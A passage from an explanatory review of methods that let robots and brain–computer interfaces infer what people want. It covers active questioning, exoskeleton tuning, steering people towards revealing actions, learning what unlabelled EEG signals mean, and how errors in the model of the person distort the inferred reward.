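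The explanations work only if people follow them. Suppose a path scores 1 point better than the alternative on distance from the person and 2 points worse on distance from the laptop. With β = 1, someone who weighs both will choose the alternative 73% of the time. A robot that assumes they ignored the laptop will infer from that choice that they want the coffee closer to them. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature the robot mentioned.

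Even when simulated people followed the explanations perfectly, performance with one poorly taught feature rose over the first few questions and then declined, because their answers gave no information about how that feature should compare with the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as features become clearer, but leave this to future work.

### When each answer takes minutes

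Some questions take a long time to answer because the person has to experience the options. An exoskeleton, a wearable device that helps with walking, has many settings, and the user can't compare two of them without trying both. Users care about outcomes, such as how tiring it is to walk, rather than the settings themselves, and the same setting may have different outcomes for different bodies.

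Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, therefore learn two things at once. One model predicts the outcomes of each setting for this user, and the other infers how much the user values each outcome. They call the outcome model a forward model, but it describes how the device affects the person's body, not how goals affect signals. Their method, SFIHILO, repeats these steps:

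1. Run a new setting on the user and measure the outcomes.
2. Ask whether the user prefers it to the previous setting.
3. Update both models.
4. For each possible next setting, predict the likely outcomes and answers, and calculate how much they would reduce the uncertainty about preferences that are still unclear.
5. Choose the setting with the largest expected reduction.

Looking ahead in this way avoids a weakness of plain information gain, which may favor a comparison between outcomes that no setting can produce, or that the machine has not yet learned to produce. A setting that reveals little about preferences can still be worth trying if it helps the machine learn to produce the outcomes it needs to ask about later.

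Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes. They counted how many questions it took before the machine predicted 90% of new comparisons correctly, and assumed two minutes per question:

| How the machine chose settings | Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By looking ahead (SFIHILO) | 413 | 13.8 hours |

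Few people would answer 413 such questions. Much of the effort went into comparisons between outcomes that the user valued almost equally, where a wrong prediction does little harm. When the test left out the closest comparisons, SFIHILO reached 90% after about 50 questions, or 100 minutes, which is more realistic for a practical device.

The advantage also depends on how the result is used. After 1,000 questions, SFIHILO and plain information gain found final settings of about the same quality. SFIHILO did better when the researchers then ruled out some of the settings, as might happen when a user changes to a different device. These results all come from simulated users, and Park and Collins say physical trials are still to come.

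### Steering people towards revealing actions

A robot can also learn about a person's goal by changing what the person does next. Ghose and colleagues look for what they call critical decision points, situations in which people with different goals would act differently. They score each situation by adding up the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals. In a corridor that leads to both doors, people walk forward whichever door they want, so the score is 0. Where the doors are in opposite directions, the predicted probability of a left step is 0.73 for one goal and 0.27 for the other, a difference of 0.46.

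At each turn, the robot simulates several sequences of its own moves and the person's likely responses. It scores each sequence by how much it would advance the task and how much the person's next action would reveal about their goal. Then it makes the first move of the best sequence, observes the response and plans again.

In the cooking task, this leads the robot to do the general jobs and leave the specific ones to the person. Suppose the meal could be a salad or a stew. The robot keeps fetching ingredients that both need, and soon the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows which meal they want. Fetching shared ingredients keeps the robot from acting for the wrong goal while it waits for this evidence.

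The researchers compared this method with three others. Bayesian Delegation updates its beliefs and helps with what seems to be the current goal, without trying to make the person's actions more revealing. Another method maximises information gain, and the third is an earlier version of the same idea that ignores what has already happened. An average meal takes 18.7 steps, and the table gives the number of unnecessary ones:

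| Method | Simulation, 30 meals | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

Information gain did badly because the robot committed too early to specific actions, such as fetching a tomato for a parfait. It narrowed its beliefs quickly but sometimes settled on the wrong meal, and the extra ingredients did not help.

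These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a kitchen. The simulated cooks followed the same kind of recipe model that generated the robot's training data. One of the researchers played the person in both tests with the real robot. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people take turns with the robot, make no mistakes and never change their goal.

The same method works in competition. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot shows itself to make the hider flee towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In trials with real robots, it caught a hider controlled by a researcher in an average of 27 time steps. A robot that explored at random needed 39 more steps, and one that simply chased the hider needed 24 more.

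### When steering changes the goal

Like the forced failures that expose confirmation bias, this method creates situations in which behaviour reveals more. But the robot's action can also give the person a goal they didn't have. Someone who hasn't decided between salad and stew may put the kale in the pan only because the robot left the pan within reach, and then carry on with a stew they did not particularly want.

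Suppose 40% of people want a stew, 40% want a salad and 20% haven't decided. Those who have decided always put the kale in the right container, and 90% of the undecided use whichever is closer. If the stew pan is closer, 58% of people use it, and nearly a third of them had no preference beforehand. A robot that assumes everyone has a fixed goal will conclude that all of them wanted stew. Its later help will make the stew easier to finish and the salad harder to return to. Most of these people will end up eating stew, so the robot's prediction will appear correct.

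Ghose and colleagues do not answer this objection, though parts of their design limit the harm. The robot prefers actions that suit many goals, and it concentrates on the task when no revealing situation is within reach. But because the method assumes that goals never change, it cannot detect when it has changed one. Ghose and colleagues list changing goals as a problem for future work. Hide-and-seek raises a further difficulty because the hider is deliberately keeping the goal secret. Outside a game, someone might have good reasons for not revealing what they want, and the planner does not take those reasons into account.

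Questions can influence people too. When a robot asks someone to focus on how close the coffee comes to them, they may start to care more about that distance. But a person can see a question and refuse to answer it, whereas steering works without their noticing.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking people to write down the meal they intend to make, or that they haven't decided, and hiding the note from the robot. They would then switch the steering on for a randomly chosen half of the people. If fewer people in that half than in the other half finish the meal they wrote down, or if the undecided people in that half more often end up with whatever the robot made easiest, the robot is changing people's goals as well as revealing them.

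## Learning what a signal means when nobody has labelled it

A robot that sees someone put kale in a pan can work out which meals the action fits. A grunt, a private gesture or a burst of brain activity gives it no such starting point. The forward model for these signals has two links, and nobody knows the second in advance:

P(signal | goal, move) = the sum over judgements of P(judgement | goal, move) × P(signal | judgement)

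The move is the machine's latest action, and the judgement is what the person thinks of it, usually just "good" or "bad". If someone wants a cursor to reach the left edge of a screen, they will probably approve of a step to the left. Approval looks different in different people's brain recordings.

### Training a decoder on labelled signals

Researchers usually get labels from a calibration task. The person watches a device whose target they know, and the researcher labels each signal according to whether the device moved towards the target. A program called a decoder then learns to turn new signals into judgements.

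Many decoders look for error-related potentials, which are changes in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices an error. Researchers record them with electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG), and the person doesn't have to press anything. The response follows people's own mistakes and mistakes they see a machine make, as the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) found consistent evidence from more than a decade of work that programs can detect the response to a single event, without averaging over many.

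Single detections are still unreliable. Suppose a decoder classifies 80% of both good and bad moves correctly, and one move in five is bad. In 1,000 moves, it will flag 160 of the 200 bad ones and 160 of the 800 good ones, so half of its flags are wrong. A machine that reversed every flagged move would undo as many good moves as bad ones.

Decoding errors do less harm when the decoder's output is used as a reward, because they average out. If each unflagged move earns 1 and each flagged move earns 0, good moves earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. After 25 tries of each, the standard error of each average is only 0.08.

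Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm this way. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, the decoder learned from the other 11, so a new user would not have to supply labels. It was right 70 to 90% of the time for most people and barely better than chance for some. At each step the arm earned 1 minus the decoded probability of an error, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

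| Reward used in training | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The same, with decoded brain signals | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a hand-designed guide to the best path | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The brain signals helped, since the arm hardly ever succeeded without extra guidance. The hand-designed reward did better in every phase, although Kim and colleagues describe the last two rows as comparable.

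In a follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight α of the brain signals:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − decoded probability of an error)

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

At a weight of 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues suggest that too much weight on a noisy signal probably made the arm overcautious. The differences between neighbouring weights are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45), so the best weight could well differ in another experiment.

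Both studies replayed recordings from the same 12-person dataset, and none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the first study's experiments again. The follow-up describes the recorded segments as streaming in sequence, but doesn't explain how error responses came to coincide with the arm's mistakes. The results therefore suggest that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but they don't show that it can learn what a person watching it wants.

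A live user would also face distractions. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, point out that the effect of context on these signals is still poorly understood. They suspected that a demanding second task would weaken the response, and tested this by having people keep a ball in place on a board while steering a cursor by imagining movements.

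### Three cells and two meanings

Calibration takes time, and some signals are impractical to label. A machine can sometimes learn what signals mean without labels, because a wrong guess about the goal makes the signals look inconsistent.

Suppose a machine moves among three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and a person wants it in cell 1. After each move it receives a signal, X or Y. The person uses X for good moves and Y for bad ones, but the machine doesn't know this. It can still work out what the judgement would have been under each goal:

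| Move | Signal | If the goal is cell 1 | If it is cell 2 | If it is cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | X | Good | Bad | Bad |
| From 1 to 2 | Y | Bad | Good | Good |
| From 2 to 3 | Y | Bad | Bad | Good |
| From 3 to 2 | X | Good | Good | Bad |
| Stay in 2 | Y | Bad | Good | Bad |

The four moves between neighbouring cells rule out cell 2 as the goal, because X would then have followed one bad move and one good one. Cell 3 fits those moves as well as cell 1 does, but with the meanings swapped: X means bad and Y means good. Repeating the moves will never distinguish the two goals, since both predict the same data.

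The signal for staying in cell 2 shows which cell the person wants. Someone who wants cell 1 would disapprove of staying there, and so would someone who wants cell 3. The signal is Y, so Y must mean bad. That is consistent with wanting cell 1, but if the person wanted cell 3, Y would have to mean both good and bad.

Staying in cell 1 would not have helped. The person would have sent X, which again fits "good" if the goal is cell 1 and "bad" if it is cell 3. To tell mirror-image goals apart, the machine needs a move that is good for both goals or bad for both.

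If people sometimes send the wrong signal, the machine needs probabilities. Suppose the person makes this mistake one time in ten, and the machine starts by treating all three goals and both meanings as equally likely. The posteriors are:

| After | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four moves | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| The four moves and one stay in cell 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The four moves and two stays in cell 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

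The machine infers the goal and the meaning of X together, and by the end it assigns a probability of 0.98 to X meaning "good".

### Choosing the goal that makes the signals consistent

EEG signals are harder to sort than X and Y, because the responses to good and bad moves overlap. In 2014, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, applied the same reasoning to brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which let people control a device through brain activity. Each signal was a list of 34 numbers, and the program worked as follows:

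1. For each candidate goal, label every past signal good or bad, as it would be if that goal were the right one.
2. Fit two bell curves to the labelled signals, one for good moves and one for bad.
3. Measure how much the two curves overlap.
4. Favour the goal with the least overlap, since wrong labels mix the two kinds of signal.

Suppose each signal is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for good and bad moves are 2 apart. Under the right goal, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, is exp(−2² ÷ 8) = 0.61. A wrong goal that mislabels a quarter of each kind of move puts the averages only 1 apart and widens both distributions, which raises the coefficient to 0.93.

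After every move, the program multiplies each goal's score by 1 minus its overlap. In this example, that multiplier is 0.39 for the right goal and 0.07 for the wrong one, so after three updates the right goal's score is nearly 190 times the wrong goal's. This exaggerates the evidence, because each update counts all the earlier signals again. The program stops when one goal's share of the total score reaches 0.99, but that does not mean the goal has a 99% chance of being right.

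The method nevertheless worked with live users. Four people watched a device move around a grid of 25 cells, one move every three seconds, and mentally judged each move. Each person did five runs with different targets. The program identified the right cell in all 20 runs, taking between 47 and 157 moves. The average was 85 moves, or just over four minutes. Ordinary calibration needs 300 to 600 examples before the device can do anything useful. Once the program has found one target, it can label all the earlier signals and find the next target faster.

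The machine has to choose its moves carefully. In tests on recorded EEG, a program that always headed for the most probable goal had not identified any target after 400 moves. A program that chose moves based only on uncertainty about the goal also did poorly, because it ignored uncertainty about the signals.

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, a paper from the same year, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues explain why using a T-shaped world with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar. A step along the crossbar is good under one goal and bad under the other, so it distinguishes the goals only if the machine knows what the signals mean. A step up or down the trunk is equally good or bad under both goals, so it reveals what the signals mean but not which goal is correct. The machine therefore needs both kinds of step.

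That paper also compared the method with ordinary calibration by replaying recorded EEG. The method never got the first target wrong. Decoders calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got it right in 23 to 50% of runs with the poorest signals and 73 to 76% with the clearest. These decoders were a rather weak baseline, however, because they stopped learning after calibration. The new method could not settle on a target within 500 moves when it was given artificial signals so poor that even a calibrated decoder would classify them correctly less than 60% of the time.

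*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) repeats the live test with eight people and a similar grid task, and reports usable control from the start without prior calibration. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) teaches people how to build such systems through a puzzle about cracking a vault's code.

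### From 25 cells to any face

These programs all choose from a short list of goals. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) extended the idea to goals that vary continuously, with a method called CURSOR. They asked people to memorise a computer-generated face, then showed them other faces, one every half second, while recording their EEG. The final dataset has 9,234 responses from 29 people.

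A list of 512 numbers describes each face, so the program can calculate the distance between any two. For a candidate target, it calculates how far each face on the screen was from that candidate and trains a model to predict those distances from the EEG. The score is

score = prediction error after shuffling the EEG responses ÷ prediction error with the responses in place

In place of labels, the method assumes that brain responses change steadily with a face's distance from the one the person has in mind. A higher score is better. Shuffling is necessary because a candidate far from every face on the screen is nearly the same distance from all of them, so those distances are easy to predict even without the brain responses.

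The scores correlated with people's judgments of similarity. In a separate study with 53 people, the faces CURSOR generated were indistinguishable from the targets. But CURSOR's output never affected which faces participants saw, because all the analysis was done after the recording sessions. The researchers also replaced the faces participants had seen with new ones at the same distances from a single new target, so that they could analyse responses for 17 different targets together.

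The new faces probably made the problem easier in one respect, because they lay in many directions from the target. In the recording sessions, the faces for each target lay along one path leading away from it. If such a path is straight and 46 units long, a face at distance d from the target is at distance 46 − d from the far end. A model that predicts one distance from the EEG can predict the other equally well, so the two ends are as hard to tell apart as cells 1 and 3. Using faces in many directions removes this symmetry, and a live system would have to choose its faces the same way.

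### Assuming that random actions are usually wrong

Consistency methods require knowing which moves would be right under each goal. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require this. In each round, the machine observes a context, takes an action and receives feedback, but nobody tells it whether the action was right. With a prosthetic arm, for example, the context might be the brain signal of someone who intends to grasp a cup, the action might be a movement of the arm, and the feedback might be another brain signal.

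The machine learns two things together. One is a policy for choosing actions, and the other is a decoder that gives each feedback signal a value from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues replace labels with three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about whether the action was right.
- Once that is settled, the feedback does not depend on the action or the context.
- Random actions are usually wrong.

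Let V be the share of a policy's actions that are right, and let g and b be the decoder's average outputs after right and wrong actions. Because of the second assumption, g and b are the same for every policy, so

average decoded reward = V × g + (1 − V) × b

The machine looks for the policy and decoder that most outperform random actions. Subtracting the same formula for random actions gives

score = (V − V of random actions) × (g − b)

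A decoder that calls everything good has g equal to b and scores zero. But the product is also positive when both factors are negative, which describes a machine that reads the feedback backwards and always does the wrong thing. The third assumption deals with this. If one action is right in each context and the decoder can separate the feedback perfectly, the scores are:

| Number of possible actions | Right actions, correct meanings | Wrong actions, swapped meanings |
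|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With two actions there is a tie, but with three or more the correct solution wins because random actions are wrong more often than right. In the three-cell example, the machine in cell 2 can go left, go right or stay, and only one of these is right for a person who wants cell 1 or cell 3. Random moves from there produce the bad signal twice as often as the good one. If the machine could not stay, both signals would be equally common.

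Learning this takes many random actions. Xie and colleagues' guarantee requires the machine to start with 2K² ÷ η² of them, where K is the number of possible actions and η is a safety margin. In these examples, η can be as large as the gap between the correct solution's score and the success rate of random actions. With ten possible actions and perfectly clear feedback, η is 0.8 and the machine needs about 313 random actions. If the feedback is less clear, so that g − b is at most 0.5, η falls to 0.35 and the number rises to about 1,633. At one action every three seconds, that would take over 80 minutes, and most of the actions would be wrong. Practical systems might need fewer, since such guarantees are usually conservative.

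Sorting the feedback into two natural groups would be faster but isn't reliable. A person's gestures might divide more clearly by which hand they use than by whether they signal approval. Xie and colleagues show that the same feedback can have several natural groupings, so a method that picks one from the feedback alone will succeed on some problems and fail on others.

### When the feedback also reflects the action

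The second assumption often fails for brain signals. In a number-guessing game, a person thinks of a number and the machine displays a guess. The person's brain responds both to whether the guess is right and to the number on the screen. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that the earlier method can fail completely in such cases.

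The example uses ten numbers. The feedback equals the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number if it is right, with 10 followed by 1. When the machine always guesses correctly, all ten feedback values are equally common, just as they are when it guesses at random, so the correct policy scores zero with any decoder. A machine that always displays 1 and treats a feedback of 1 as approval gets that feedback 90% of the time, compared with 10% for random guesses, so it scores 0.8. The method would therefore prefer this machine to the correct policy, even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

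The 2022 method analyses each action separately. For the guess "7", it trains one function to predict from the context whether 7 is right, and another to decode the same thing from the feedback. It rewards the two functions for agreeing on real pairs of context and feedback, and for disagreeing when the pairs have been shuffled. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

loss = −2 × covariance of the prediction and the decoded value

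The covariance measures how much the two functions' outputs rise and fall together. If the person has 7 in mind one time in ten and both functions are perfect, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It is also 0.09 if both are exactly reversed, so the method still cannot tell approval from disapproval.

To settle that, the machine needs outside information about how often each action is right. When it guesses at random, 7 is usually wrong, so if the decoder labels 7 as right 90% of the time, the machine swaps the meanings. This works for any action that the designer knows is right clearly more or clearly less than half the time under some way of behaving. An action that is right about half the time stays ambiguous.

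Some outside assumption is unavoidable. The machine learns nothing new from feedback that only repeats the context and the action, even if those two things completely determine what is right. Xie and colleagues tested their method on standard classification datasets and on a simulated number-guessing game that used recorded scans of people's brain activity, so nobody controlled the machine live.

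### Knowing how often each meaning occurs

Some devices are designed so that each meaning occurs a known proportion of the time. In one kind of brain-controlled speller, groups of letters flash on a screen, and the user's brain gives a distinctive response, the P300, when the letter they want lights up. Only one flash in six contains that letter. After 600 flashes, a program can sort the signals into two groups and conclude that the group of about 100 contains the responses to the wanted letter. *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2017) develops methods of this kind. Proportions can't identify the groups if both meanings are equally common, and a machine that moves about a grid can't guarantee a particular ratio of good moves to bad.

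A machine can also combine unlabelled signals with a reward it already understands. *Teaching a Robot with Unlabeled Instructions* describes a robot that has a predefined reward function and feedback from the person as well as the instructions, so it can learn what an instruction means as it learns the task. Tests in simulation and with a real robot showed faster learning.

### Looking for an interface that people find easy

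Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, use neither a list of goals nor judgements of individual moves. Their aim is to turn a person's commands, such as gestures, into actions. They assume that people give less noisy commands when an interface is easier to use, whatever they are trying to do with it. They score an interface by its mutual information, which measures how much a change in the situation reveals about the command that came with it:

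score = H(command) − H(command | situation before and after)

H is entropy in bits. The first term is high if people use a variety of commands, and the second is low if a given change nearly always goes with the same command. If a person uses an interface's two keys equally often and each change goes with its usual key 95% of the time, the score is 0.71 bits. If the person is confused and the figure is 70%, the score falls to 0.12 bits. Someone who gives up and always presses the same key scores zero.

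The program, MIMI, starts with a random interface. The person makes ten attempts at whatever they want to do, the program estimates the score, and a search method chooses the next interface to try.

Reddy and colleagues first checked the score against 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing games with keyboards or eye trackers. The correlation between an interface's rank by score and its rank by actual success averaged 0.43. In all five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful. The score may therefore be good enough to identify the best interface, even though it ranks the others only roughly.

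The researchers then tested MIMI with live users. Twelve people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose movements had been altered. After less than 30 minutes of training, they reached their targets faster than with a random interface. A random interface is a weak baseline, and the study did not show that MIMI matches an interface trained on labelled commands. In a second test, the first author, who was the only player, landed the spacecraft in Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam.

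This method avoids the problem of swapped meanings by relying on the person to adapt. If two keys swap effects and the person gets used to the change, the score is as high and the interface as useful as before. This works for commands because people can change them, but it would not work for error-related potentials, which people do not choose.

The score can also be high when a person's commands have no effect. Suppose a cart rolls back and forth by itself, and a person presses "left" whenever it is on the right and "right" whenever it is on the left. The cart's position perfectly predicts the command, so the score is a full bit. Reddy and colleagues expect people's commands to become erratic when an interface does not respond properly, but a patient person who keeps giving the right command could still produce a high score for a useless interface.

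### Symmetric tasks, drifting signals and people who adapt

Designers can detect symmetry before they collect any data. For each pair of goals, they list the judgement each available move would receive and check whether swapping "good" and "bad" turns one list into the other. If it does, no amount of interaction will distinguish the goals. Grizou and colleagues recommend adding a stop action that is correct only at the target, which breaks the symmetry just as staying in cell 2 does. If the person can answer questions, the machine could also ask whether its last move was good. In the three-cell example, one answer from a person who is right nine times in ten would favour cell 1 over cell 3 by nine to one, the same as one stay in cell 2.

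If the list of goals leaves out the right one, one of the listed goals will still make the signals look more consistent than the others do, and the program may become confident in that goal. A designer could guard against this by requiring a minimum level of consistency, but consistency may also be low because the person's signals are unclear. Grizou and colleagues compare goals only with one another because people's signals differ so much in quality.

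Drift is hard to handle because a change in meaning can look like a change of goal. Suppose the person in the three-cell example starts using X for bad moves and Y for good ones. For moves between neighbouring cells, the signals are then the same as if the person had kept the old meanings but now wanted cell 3. Staying in cell 2 again distinguishes the two explanations, because the signal is still Y if the goal has changed but X if the meanings have. A machine therefore has to repeat such moves from time to time, even after it seems to have learned the code.

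Real signals usually change less drastically. Grizou and colleagues tested abrupt changes by switching from EEG recorded in one task to EEG from the same person in another. Their program used only the most recent 250 signals, so old ones gradually dropped out. If a decoder trained on the old signals could still classify more than 70% of the new ones correctly, the program recovered and identified over 20 targets in the next 400 moves. For greater changes, they suggest starting again may be better. The guarantees for interaction-grounded learning assume that the relation between rewards and feedback never changes, but Xie and colleagues hope the approach will eventually let interfaces recalibrate themselves as sensors shift.

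Recordings cannot show how people adapt to the machine. Grizou and colleagues note that people may change their signals if they think a robot has misunderstood them, and that brain responses can depend on how often the machine makes mistakes. A machine that makes many wrong moves while exploring early on may therefore learn from responses that change once it performs better.

The person's adaptation can also undo what the machine has learned. Suppose the machine has the meanings of X and Y reversed and heads for cell 3. The person concludes that they have mixed up the buttons and swaps them, just as the machine corrects its own interpretation, so the machine misreads the signals again. This would be less likely if the machine updated more slowly, or if it showed how it interpreted the last signal so that the person knew whether to change anything.

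## Testing the inference when the model of the person is wrong

A machine that applies Bayes' rule to a poor model of the person still gets a posterior, which can look very certain. Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times and picks A six times. The machine gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that A is worse by 1. Each choice of B cancels one choice of A, as opposite steps did in the hall with two doors, so after six As and four Bs the odds that A is better are exp(2β) to 1.

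If the person's β is 0.405, they pick the better option 60% of the time, and the correct odds that they prefer A, given the ten choices, are 2.25 to 1. A machine that assumes a β of 5 gets odds of about 22,000 to 1 from the same choices, even though nearly a third of the people who choose this way prefer B.

The log loss measures the damage. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the truth, so lower is better:

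| What the machine does | Probability that A is better | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the choices | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Assumes β = 0.405 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Assumes β = 5 | 0.99995 | 3.08 |

A machine that assumes a β of 5 would do better to ignore the choices altogether. Bayes' rule can't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. Checking how well each hypothesis predicts the choices would catch the problem. If β were 5, the probability that someone who prefers A would pick B four times in ten would be about 4 in 10 million, and someone who prefers B would be even less likely to make these choices. Since neither hypothesis fits, the model must be wrong.

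### Good predictions from the wrong goal

A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their goal. A fitting program adjusts the model until its predictions match the person's behaviour, but it has no record of the actual goal to compare with the inferred one. The network that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward.

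Long-term plans make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a woman who hates cold water swims in a lake every morning for 50 days to prepare for a race, and then enters the race. In one model, she loves cold water, so each training swim has a probability of 0.999 and entering the race has a probability of 0.01. Another model has the right goal but includes a one-in-ten chance that she stays in bed on any given day, so each swim and the race have a probability of 0.9. Her whole record is about twice as probable under the model with the wrong goal as under the model with the right one. If she trains for 100 mornings, it is about 380 times as probable.

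A machine that relied on the better-fitting model would arrange more cold swims for her after the race. It would also mispredict what she does if a heated pool opens nearby, so a new situation can expose the error. Ordinary records often can't expose it, because companies tend to hold short records of many people, and these may not cover the race.

Observing a person in new situations does not always show which theory of them is right either. A smoker who wishes to quit might turn down an effective treatment because they expect to relapse. The theory that they value smoking would predict that refusal too. A machine can reject this theory only if it has some of the assumptions about people that human observers already share.

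### How much harm a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the error in the model by its divergence from the person, which is the average of

log(real probability of an action ÷ its probability under the model)

over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of zero.

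Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging theorem about continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence between model and person, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the machine infers a badly wrong reward. They describe the error as arbitrarily large, but the theorem shows only that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards the machine considers, so the range of those rewards still limits the error.

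In a rough version of their example, a dial runs from 0 to 1, and the machine has to infer which end the person likes. The person likes the low end but has an odd habit that makes one tiny range of settings near the top a billion times more likely than it would otherwise be. If that range is a trillionth of the dial wide, the person still lands in it less than once in a thousand tries, and the Boltzmann rule describes almost everything they do. But if the machine's only observation falls in that range, it will infer that the person likes high settings.

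Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's habit has to coincide with exactly the actions in the data. Their other main theorem is more hopeful and rests on two assumptions:

1. A single reward fits the data best under the correct model of the person.
2. If the log-probability of any action is plotted against the reward, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This property, strong log-concavity, has to hold for both the person and the model.

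Then, on average over the data the person might produce,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. For example, suppose A is better than B by 1, the person's β is 0.6 and the machine assumes it is 1. With plenty of data, the machine infers a difference of 0.6, an error of 0.4. If it considers only differences between −2 and 2, the bound on the error is 0.74. If it considers differences between −5 and 5, the bound rises to 2.3, because very strong preferences all lead to nearly the same choices and c becomes small. If the difference can be any size, c is zero and there is no bound.

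The first assumption often fails, as the examples of potential shaping showed. Hong and colleagues adopt it to study errors in the model separately from identifiability. The second assumption excludes people for whom an action becomes less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. That seems reasonable for single choices, since making chocolate better should not make anyone switch to vanilla. But it can fail in simple tasks with several steps. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, as if two prizes lay in that direction. Going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Many real routes lead towards more than one thing, so a designer should check this assumption for each task.

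Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions do. These limits are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.9 for the person, the formula allows a divergence of up to 1,200, which is too large to be informative.

The experiments gave better results than the formulas guarantee. In simulated grid worlds, a walker could stop at a nearby prize worth 1 or take a dangerous route to one worth 3. Some walkers underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the landing pad's location from the actions of players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. In every case, small divergences between the assumed model and the person's actual behavior went with small errors in the inferred reward.

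For a test based on real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then used the network as a stand-in for a person and gave the machine a series of models of that person, ranging from a near-perfect player to the network itself. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model got closer to the network.

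This is fairly good evidence that ordinary biases do not behave like the dial example. But the machine had to infer only one number in each experiment, and the models in the last test improved by moving directly towards the right answer. In practice, researchers do not know where the right answer is, and may improve one part of a model while leaving another wrong.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

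The conclusion also depends on how researchers measure error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to using squared distance. It is large between someone who values tea at 300 and coffee at 200 and someone who values them at 3 and 2, though both rank the drinks the same way. It is very small between someone who values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0 and someone with the reverse values, though a machine should serve them different drinks.

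Skalse and Abate use a different measure. It removes harmless differences such as potential shaping, scales both reward functions to the same size, and then takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward.

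This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and Abate ask when a model is guaranteed to work for every reward function under consideration, so a single bad case breaks the guarantee. Hong and colleagues tested particular biases with particular rewards. A designer who repeats their tests successfully will have evidence about the biases tested, but no guarantee about others.

An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2022), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asks only whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. It uses two standards. The inferred reward might have to give the same best policy as the true one, or it might have to rank all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the results:

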